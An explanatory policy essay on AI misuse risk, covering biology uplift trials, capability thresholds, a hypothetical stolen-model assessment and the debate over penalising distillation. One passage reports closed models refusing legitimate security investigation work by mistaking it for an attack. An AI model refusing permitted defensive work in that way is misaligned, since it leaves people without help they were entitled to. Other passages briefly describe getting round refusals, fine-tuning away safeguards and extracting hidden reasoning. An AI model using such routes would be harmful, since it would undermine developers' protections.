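A more capable model won't much help attackers who lack materials, money or practical skill. The most direct evidence comes from a biology laboratory. By early 2025, models looked very capable on written tests. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties.

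Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models help beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups spent eight weeks working without instruction on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus isn't known to cause disease.

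The core sequence was to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), though the difference could be chance. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

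The trial can't rule out a sizeable effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a wide margin of error.

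The tasks were also easier than a real attempt would be, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and did them separately instead of as one project. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, so more practised users might have got more help.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, on computer-based tasks, novices with the same kind of model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But the models often did better alone than the novices they were helping, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Working scientists seem to have a similar experience. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the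 laboratory.

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing a task and find hard to put into words. If a lack of it stopped the novices, better models would not have helped them much. But a later study of the trial's records, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that the models were often at fault. It looked at the DNA assembly task, where participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

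Many of the 56 requested several pieces, some of them wrong, and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, so laboratory skill was a smaller obstacle than it first appeared. If the 31 others who requested materials had also chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

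Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. This is worrying for safety, but it supports the second premise. If bad advice held the novices back, they will get more help from a model that gives better advice and less from a copy that has lost some of its accuracy.

The reanalysis comes from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose staff have also argued that lab inexperience is a weak defence. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) write that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. But even foundational skills were hard for most novices in the trial, since more than half of those who made the right choices still failed to assemble the DNA in eight weeks.

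Nobody appears to have repeated the laboratory trial with 2026 models. Later trials have asked people to write plans instead. Amazon ran a large one, discussed below, which bears mainly on whether thresholds work as alarms. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller trial, with 20 participants, that compared Beam, the company's open-weight model, with Kimi K3 on a written plan. The result was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for K3, but there was an outlier and the difference was not statistically significant. Such a trial can't show whether K3 is more dangerous than Beam in practice.

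Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. METR calls for trials with experts but expects them to be much harder to run. How much a model's capability limits harm therefore depends on who holds the model. Limited capability was one of several obstacles for a novice in 2025, but it could be the main one for a trained biologist.

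### How steeply harm rises

The case for a natural line is strongest for long tasks that fail if any step fails. If a model completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes all n of them with probability

pⁿ

A model that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 32-step task 72% of the time, while one that is 95% reliable completes it only 19% of the time. A copy that keeps 96% of the original's per-step reliability (0.95/0.99) therefore completes the task only about a quarter as often.

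The table shows the chance of completing tasks of different lengths.

| Reliability per step | 8 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 3% | below 0.01% |
| 95% | 66% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 92% | 72% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Success rises steeply with step reliability, but the rise comes at a different point for each task length. To have a 50% chance of success, a model needs a step reliability of 91.7% on the 8-step task, 97.9% on the 32-step task and 99.3% on the 100-step task. A cutoff that suits one kind of attack will therefore be too strict or too lax for another. Raising step reliability from 95% to 97% on the 32-step task doubles the success rate to 38%, but it doesn't turn a harmless model into a dangerous one.

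The calculation also assumes that a failure at one step doesn't change the chances at any other, that every step is equally hard, and that the model can never go back after a failure. In a real attack, failures often have a common cause. If a model misunderstands the target's software in 5% of its attempts and fails every step of those, but makes no mistakes in the rest, its average reliability at each step is 95%. It also completes the whole task 95% of the time, rather than the 19% that the calculation gives.

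Retries have a similar effect. If a model with 95% reliability per step detects every failure and can retry each step once, its reliability per step rises to 99.75% and its success rate on the 32-step task rises to 92%. The better model would succeed 99.7% of the time with the same opportunity, so the weaker copy would succeed more than nine-tenths as often as the better model, compared with a quarter as often without retries. But if the copy detects only half of its failures, it succeeds 43% of the time. For a distilled model, losing some ability to check its work could therefore matter more than losing a few points of accuracy.

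Kimi K3's results allow a rough comparison, because the simulated attack that the British and American institutes used also had 32 steps. K3 completed one of its ten attempts. If the steps were equally hard and independent, that would imply a reliability of about 93% per step, and K3 would have got through 12 steps on average. It actually reached step 17 on average, which would correspond to a reliability of about 96% per step and a success rate of about 25%. Later steps may have been harder, or K3 may have been unlucky, but ten attempts are too few to tell which.

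Finding where harm rises in practice would require connecting test scores with actual damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) attempts this for cyberattacks. It estimates the risk without AI, then how that risk changes with models' performance on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. This is more useful than picking a round number for a threshold. But some of the inputs are estimates by people and language models, so a steep section of the resulting curve could reflect their assumptions rather than anything attackers have done.

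### Weak models with many targets

For harms that an attacker can repeat cheaply, a low grade can be misleading. If N is the number of targets, q the chance of success against each and h the harm from each success, the expected harm is

N × q × h

If a model succeeds once in ten tries and is used against 1,000 targets, it produces about 100 successes. A better model used against 20 targets can produce at most 20. The better model would cause more harm only if each of its successes did more than five times as much damage.

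An attacker may have good reasons to use the weaker model much more. They can keep using a downloaded copy indefinitely, whereas the developer of a closed model can ban their account after a few attacks. The weaker model may also be cheaper. By UK AISI's cost figures, a budget that pays for 20 tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 would pay for about 890 with DeepSeek's open V4-Pro, though the ratio could differ for harder tasks.

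An attacker can also make up for low reliability by trying the same target repeatedly. In the 32-step example, six independent attempts at 95% reliability per step have the same 72% chance of at least one success as a single attempt at 99%. This holds only if failures set the attacker back little and don't warn the victim.

These conditions hold for only some harms. A fraudster who sends a clumsy message to the wrong person loases almost nothing. Someone trying to build a biological weapon would use up materials and risk arrest with every attempt, and might not get a second chance. Even for fraud and extortion, the number of attacks can't grow without limit, because criminals need time to extort money from each victim, and defenders who see the first hundred attacks can block the rest.

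Documented misuse of small open models fits this pattern, as far as the evidence goes. The clearest case is the fake intimate images that Kapoor and colleagues linked to open image generators, which can run on a home computer. Producing such an image takes one short step, a failed attempt has no consequences, and the harm grows with the number of victims. A grade for general capability would have put these models near the bottom.

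There is less evidence about small language models. In 2023, sellers on a criminal forum advertised WormGPT, a tool for writing fraudulent emails. They had reportedly built it on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. We don't know how much fraud WormGPT caused. The Chinese military project ChatBIT showed that people will adapt a weak model for serious purposes, but there is no evidence that it harmed anyone. According to the Semafor column, China's open models don't yet appear capable of much damage, but they could become valuable to hackers.

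The lack of cases is weak evidence that small models are harmless. Developers of closed models can find abuse in their own records and publish it, but nobody keeps such records for a model on a criminal's laptop, and a fraudulent email doesn't show which model wrote it. The scale example shows that low-graded models can cause serious harm in total, but outside fake images, there is little evidence of how often they have.

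A threshold can be useful for rare, difficult attacks but nearly useless for common, easy ones. Once a model is good enough to carry out an easy attack, its price, speed and lack of safeguards probably predict harm better than its capability does.

### How long a grade lasts

People can do more with a model's released weights over time, because they can train the model further, give it better tools (see "Reused and altered models") and learn how to use it well. METR points out that outside developers may take months to build tools that make a model more useful, so even a careful trial at release could underestimate its later effect.

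Tse and colleagues use DeepSeek's R1 to explain why comparing a model with its alternatives on release day isn't enough to determine how much harm it could cause. If people can get round a model's refusals, better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and later fine-tuning can weaken the protections further. They propose agreeing in advance on changes that would trigger a new evaluation. They would also base the amount of scrutiny on how the model compares with others. Open models that surpass the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards.

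A fixed grade would be too low for a model that somebody has since improved, but it can also become too high. If a model is dangerous mainly because it can exploit certain known flaws, it becomes less dangerous as people install the updates that fix them.

Testing an open model again has some use, even though nobody can recall published weights. If the grade gets worse, companies that host the model can restrict it, and software maintainers can speed up their updates. But for open weights, the fourth premise is false unless the grade includes a date and the budget and tools it assumes. A grade for a closed model can last longer, because the developer still controls the model.

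### Thresholds as alarms

Many people who support thresholds would reply that a threshold marks where evaluators should start looking more closely, not where harm begins. Because it sits well below the level they are worried about, it can still be useful when scores are inaccurate and harm rises gradually. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra when it couldn't rule out the Critical level and ran further tests.

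A grade still has to flag the dangerous cases and leave enough of the others unflagged. Amazon's trial is a rare test of this because it compared a quick screening measure with a more thorough one. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 people without specialist expertise to write plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had only public tools such as web search, some had an unreleased Amazon model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with its help. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

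The screening measure was the share of model-assisted work in which the specialists judged the model's instructions expert-level. A share of 10% or more counted as passing the mark. The thorough measure was material uplift, meaning a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who started with the model and for people who revised their plans with it.

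| Field | Rated expert level | Passed the 10% mark | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | Yes | No |
| Biological | 19% | Yes | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | Yes | No |

All four fields reached the mark, but the closer study confirmed a problem only in the radiological field. The mark was useful as an alarm because it flagged that field, though it also led to three further investigations that did not confirm a problem. It failed as a way to rank dangers. The chemical field had the highest share of expert-level ratings but no material uplift, so no higher mark would have picked out the radiological field alone. A mark of 50% would have flagged both fields, and one just above 68% would have flagged only the chemical field.

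The results can't show how often such an alarm would miss a real danger, because no field stayed below the threshold. The closer study could also have missed a danger, since it required uplift in two comparisons and the chemical results came near the limit in one respect. Nobody carried out the plans, so the specialists could only estimate how likely the attacks were to work.

Amazon could act on the alarm because it hadn't released the model. Gupta and colleagues report that the company changed the model's training and content filters, and that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested. The filters would not have applied to a leaked or published copy, and somebody could have tried to reverse the training.

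Laboratory trials can also take longer than the time available before a release. METR reports that the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run, while companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR also argues that benchmarks can no longer rule out biological risk, because models now beat experts on most of them. Every leading model will therefore trigger a warning that depends on these benchmarks.

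METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests in between. It limits the proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, such as closed models, whose safeguards the company can tighten if a later trial finds a problem. For open weights, the large trial would have to come before publication.

A safety margin could in principle replace some of that study, but it might have to be very wide. On Moonshot's exploit test, further training raised K3's score by 57 points before any cuts. If a score of 80 were dangerous, a margin wide enough to cover a gain of that size would put the warning threshold at 23, and every model whose score Moonshot published would reach it. A narrower margin would be more practical, but it would assume that nobody with Moonshot's resources would train the model further.

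The alarm defence therefore works best for closed models, whose developers can wait for the closer study and act on it. For open weights, it works only if the developer is willing to delay publication until the study is finished. Once a copy is circulating, its release can no longer be delayed, so an alarm can at most help evaluators decide which of the many derived models to examine first.

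## Reaching a judgement on one model

After an alarm or a news report draws attention to a derived model, somebody has to decide how seriously to take it. In a hypothetical case, a developer discovers that an unknown group has copied a file from its servers. The file contains a closed model with 1 trillion weights, compressed to 4 bits each. The finished model went on sale two months ago, but the stolen copy lacks the final stage of training, in which the model learned to carry out long tasks with software tools and to refuse harmful requests.

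The developer is mainly worried that criminals will use the copy to break into small companies' networks and demand money. On the developer's simulated network, the finished model completes 60% of attacks, and the best freely downloadable model completes 25%. The developer's analysts would call the theft serious if somebody got the copy to 40% and used it to do substantially more damage than a freely downloadable model would have allowed. These figures and the estimates that follow are assumptions chosen to show the method.

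### Six questions about the stolen copy

The developer can find out what the copy retains by testing its own version of the same file. Skilful compression probably removes little ability, though perhaps more on long tasks. The missing training matters more, and its share of computing power has grown. Hindustan Times reports that American companies now spend over half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. If the copy as it stands completes 5% to 15% of the simulated attacks, then on that result alone a criminal would do better to download the free model.

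Restoring the rest could be cheap or very expensive. If the developer spent $200 million on computing, half of it on the missing stage, repeating that stage would cost $100 million. The group could instead train the copy on another model's demonstrations of long tasks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that developers can hide a model's reasoning but not its actions, because the tools for editing files and running tests mostly run on the customer's machine. Collecting such demonstrations from Claude has become harder. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers obtain by 90% to 99%, and it now charges even for requests that Claude refuses on suspicion of distillation.

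A copy that already has most of the knowledge may need few demonstrations, though. Suppose $10,000 would bring it to 15–30%, and $1 million to 30–50%. Since nobody knows the group's budget or skill, the analysts put the chance that the copy reaches 40% at between 20% and 60%, with a best guess of 35%.

The third question is what else the group could use. In late 2026, free models were well behind the best closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index, and suggests that a lag of three to six months could grow to nine. A wide gap makes a stolen closed model more valuable to an attacker. But restoring the copy takes time, and a better free model might come out in the meantime. The analysts think there is a 60% to 90% chance that no free model matches the restored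 copy while the group is using it.

Hardware is unlikely to stop the group. The 500-gigabyte file fits on one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, which would cost $768 a day at $4 per chip-hour. If the server runs 20 attacks a day, each costs about $38, and ten servers could attempt 200 a day. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad wouldn't affect the group. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, it applies above the equivalent of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, over 90 times as many as the group needs.

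What the group wants is much less clear. A rival company might only study the model, while a criminal gang would put it to work or sell it. The analysts put the chance that the copy ends up in the hands of somebody who uses it for extortion at 10% to 60%. (An intelligence service might use it for spying, which would need a separate assessment.)

Defenders have had the finished model for two months. That is long enough to find and fix some flaws in widely used software, but the fixes do little to protect a small company that installs updates late and has nobody monitoring its network. The analysts estimate a 70% to 95% chance that enough targets remain exposed for the attacks to do serious damage.

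Finally, the developer can close the security gap the group used, but it can't recall the file. The police might seize the only copy if they find the group within weeks. If the group has shared the file by then, the loss is permanent. This limits what a response can achieve, but it doesn't change the chance that the case is serious.

| Condition | Low | Best guess | High | Overall chance if only this answer varies |
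|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody restores the copy to 40% | 20% | 35% | 60% | 3.6% to 10.8% |
| No free model is as good | 60% | 75% | 90% | 5.0% to 7.6% |
| The holder uses it for extortion | 10% | 30% | 60% | 2.1% to 12.6% |
| Enough targets remain exposed | 70% | 80% | 95% | 5.5% to 7.5% |

Multiplying the four best guesses gives an overall chance of 6.3%. The same calculation gives 0.8% with the four low estimates and 31% with the four high ones.

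### When to treat the case as serious

Whether 6.3% is a lot depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the case is serious, C the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the developer treats the case as serious, it wastes C with probability 1 − p. If it treats the case as minor, it loses M with probability p. Treating it as serious is therefore better on average when

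pM > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + M)

If a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, the threshold is about 1%.

Suppose a full response, with emergency software updates and warnings to thousands of companies, would cost $5 million. A serious case would cause $420 million of damage, and the response would prevent a quarter of that, or $105 million. A miss would cost $100 million more than a correct response, which is 20 times the cost of a false alarm. The developer should therefore treat the case as serious if the probability that it is serious exceeds about 4.8%. The estimate of 6.3% is just above that threshold, so the developer should treat this case as serious.

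Two estimates in the table could reverse this verdict within their ranges, the chance that somebody can restore the copy and the chance that the holder wants to use it for extortion. The developer can't quickly learn who has the file, but it can try to restore the copy itself, much as OpenAI tested gpt-oss. If a good team spends $1 million and the copy still scores far below 40%, the analysts might lower the chance of restoration to 10%, and the overall chance would fall to 1.8%. If the team succeeds easily, the analysts might raise the chance of restoration to 80%, and the overall chance would rise to 14.4%. A new free model that scored above 40% would also reverse the verdict, because the stolen copy would then add little, even though it would be as dangerous as before.

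The last question, whether the loss can be undone, can also reverse the judgement. If the group has already shared the file widely, the response might prevent only 5% of the $420 million in damage. That is $21 million, or $16 million after subtracting the $5 million cost of responding, and the probability needed to justify the response rises to 5/21, or about 24%. The theft would be just as harmful, but an expensive response would achieve less. Cheaper measures are justified at lower probabilities. If warning the main security companies costs $50,000 and would prevent $5 million of damage in a serious case, it is worthwhile at any probability above 1%. The developer shouldn't wait for the result of its restoration test before sending that warning.

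The multiplication also assumes that the answers are independent, which is doubtful. Suppose extortionists are more skilled than other possible holders and would restore the copy 70% of the time, and everyone else 20%. With a 30% chance that the holder is an extortionist, the average is still 35%, which matches the table's best guess. But only the extortionists matter for this harm, and using their 70% doubles the overall chance to 12.6%. An analyst should therefore estimate how likely restoration is for the holders who would do damage, instead of averaging over everyone who might have the file.

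### Why people who agree on capability disagree

Two people could accept every test result in this case, and the 6.3%, and still reach different verdicts without either being wrong about the model. Someone who insures hospitals might think a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the line at 2%. The head of a company that builds its products on open weights might fear that an alarm will lead to restrictions on all downloadable models. If that makes a miss seem only five times as bad as a false alarm, the line is 17%.

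They might also disagree about whether to include the comparison with free models. Someone who cares about absolute danger would leave out the second row of the table, raising the overall chance to 8.4%. Someone who accepts the ratchet objection might also leave it out, because each model that adds little makes the next one easier to excuse.

People disagree in similar ways about whole countries. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need before it could slow down. None had a clear answer, although Chinese models consistently trail in evaluations. Qian argues that people decide how big a lead is enough "less by benchmarks than by perceived threats", which would explain why new test results rarely settle the argument.

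### The case for penalties now

American policymakers face the same kind of decision over Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of Claude and ChatGPT. They don't know how much this adds to the danger, but some analysts want them to act anyway. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concedes that people disagree about how serious the threat is, but argues that the attacks' potential for harm justifies precaution "regardless of their current efficacy".

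The memo makes three proposals. The Commerce Department should consider putting the companies on the Entity List. Suppliers would then need licences to provide them with American technology, and these would normally be refused. The government should also assess whether it can sanction the companies under a 2022 law against trade-secret theft. Finally, the standards agency NIST should explore minimum defences for model providers, cloud companies and resellers, since smaller firms often lack the expertise to protect themselves.

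Remler and Hayum (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a report also called *Adversarial Distillation*, written for another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They think the existing evidence is enough to act on, and write that if distillation weren't benefiting these companies, it would be "a remarkable strategic error". They also suspect that Chinese companies depend on distillation because China has few firms that supply expert-written training data. beren, whose own company distils, disagrees. He thinks Chinese experts could provide the data and that companies distil because it is vastly cheaper. If he is right, blocking distillation would mainly raise the companies' costs and have less effect on what they can eventually build.

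CNAS points out that the plan to use the Entity List might not stop American firms from serving a listed company, because the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat a model's answers as a controlled export. Remler and Hayum therefore want the president to declare a national emergency, which would give him the power to ban such services. They propose first imposing financial sanctions on the resellers that disguise where requests come from and banning services to the Chinese developers. If the developers don't stop, they would face full financial sanctions too. CNAS also asks for legal guidance that would let American companies share signs of a campaign, such as suspicious accounts or coded fingerprints of prompts, without breaking competition or privacy law.

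The threat of penalties may already have had some effect. ByteDance's founder has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, and AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a report that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. According to a second report, he imposed the ban because distillation can close the gap with Claude but is unlikely to produce something better. The ban therefore only partly supports the claim that penalties work.

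Neither think tank estimates how much harm a false alarm would do, though the decision rule depends on that as much as on the harm from a miss. Sanctions could hurt companies that gained little from distillation, and they could provoke retaliation. Defences can also harm honest customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. A legitimate business suspected by mistake would then get worse answers and might not know why.

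### Sokhansanj's case for finding out first

Sokhansanj would act at once against fraudulent access but wait for better evidence before going further. He wants companies to share information about suspicious accounts, and prosecutors to use computer fraud law against people who return under false identities after a company cuts them off. CNAS supports similar measures, so they mainly disagree about further penalties and whether to treat distillation as theft.

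Sokhansanj argues that distillation generally isn't theft under current law. Copyright doesn't protect text that a model wrote without enough human authorship, and ordinary answers are hardly secret when anyone with an account can get them. IAPS itself calls applying trade secret law to distillation a novel interpretation. Sokhansanj says the case would be different if distillers could get full hidden reasoning, but in July 2026 he wrote that there was no evidence of this. Since then, researchers have shown that outsiders could extract such reasoning, and OpenAI has described a campaign that tried to. His argument remains strong for ordinary answers but is weaker for reasoning traces.

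To establish whether distillation is a real safety problem, he suggests that CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, study four questions:

1. Does distillation materially improve dangerous capabilities?
2. Does it transfer safeguards or strip them away?
3. Can open-weight models that are already available provide the same help?
4. Which kinds of access to a model matter most?

The first and third correspond to the first two rows of the table above. The fourth would show which defences are worth using. For example, if student models learn most from a model's visible actions, hiding its reasoning protects less than developers hope.

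A study may not be able to measure the overall effect because, according to CNAS, training a leading Chinese model with and without the distilled data would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that researchers can't get. Comparing finished models doesn't help much either. Chinese models do better on practical science and coding tests than on abstract puzzles, but this could be because the practical skills are easier to distil or because the companies chose to concentrate on them. Sokhansanj's questions are narrower, and CAISI could answer the third for a particular skill by comparing closed and open models as teachers for a small model.

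Whether to wait for such a study also depends on how fast the harm arrives. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that distillation is a serious danger, and that the loss from a miss would be 20 times the loss from a false alarm, C. Under the decision rule, it should act now rather than never, but it could also study the question first. Acting now has a 70% chance of being a false alarm, so the expected loss is 0.7C. A study that gives the right answer avoids this loss, but if the danger is real, a share s of the avoidable harm happens during the delay, for an expected loss of 0.3 × s × 20C, or 6sC. Waiting is better if s is below 0.7/6, or about 12%.

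A six-month study would meet that condition if the avoidable harm were spread evenly over five years, since s would be 10%, but not if most of the harm came within the next year. CNAS believes the time left to act is shrinking because AI may soon speed up its own development, so it would expect a high s. An inconclusive study would also weaken the case for waiting. Sokhansanj's position is therefore most convincing for sanctions, which are costly and hard to withdraw, and for questions that CAISI could answer in months.

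### What has happened since the defences tightened

Events in the autumn of 2026 were an unplanned test of the first question, at least for general capability. OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder, and in November The Business Times carried a Reuters report that Z.AI and Moonshot had both slowed down. One unnamed person blamed better safeguards for part of the delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5. Another said Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

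The new restrictions on overseas chips took effect in the same month, so the causes are hard to separate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects the distillation defences to slow updates to existing models sooner, and the chip restrictions to affect the long initial training of new flagships. A delay to a flagship as large as GLM-5.5 could easily have both causes.

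The most specific estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, as described by ChinaTalk. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation cuts that lead by 6.5 months. But it had little evidence, and some of it, such as DeepSeek's experiments with small student models, may not apply to models near the frontier. Even an accurate figure wouldn't answer Sokhansanj's third question, because we can't tell from six months of general progress how much more harm an attacker could do.

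This uncertainty is one reason to prefer restrictions on chips. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* favoured them over sanctions in July because nobody knew how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation. Chip controls slow a company however much it relied on distillation, but they do not stop a group that needs only eight chips to run a stolen copy.

Congress has also moved further on chips than on distillation. In early December, its leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. A bill to penalise distillation passed a House committee in April. A milder bill from October would have NIST define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards against them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense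 Standards*.

### Who gains from each verdict

Anthropic says Chinese companies are close to the frontier because of distillation and loopholes in chip controls. It would benefit commercially from action against both. However, Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's own defences may cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue, so it is prepared to give up some revenue for its position. That doesn't show whether it is mainly protecting the public or its future sales.

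Cloud companies have mixed incentives. CNAS notes that they earn money from both American models and the Chinese models allegedly copied from them, and that Amazon promises customers it won't show their requests to a model's developer. Resellers earn more when they pass on more requests, so they have little reason to look for distillers. The think tanks don't sell models, but they have funders. Coefficient Giving, which funds much work on AI risk, paid for the CNAS report.

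On the other side, over 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, CBS News reports. They argued that defenders need models comparable to attackers' models. For example, closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the July break-in because they mistook its work for an attack. Many of the signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that free models run on, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that "free AI should be great for hardware".

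The investment firm Sequoia Capital argues in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that American companies should have a lawful way to turn the abilities of leading closed models into cheaper models that they own, because they may otherwise come to depend on Chinese ones. A broad ban on distillation would make it harder to build these cheaper models. Sokhansanj raises a similar concern that giving developers new rights over their models' outputs could protect them from American competitors as well as Chinese ones.
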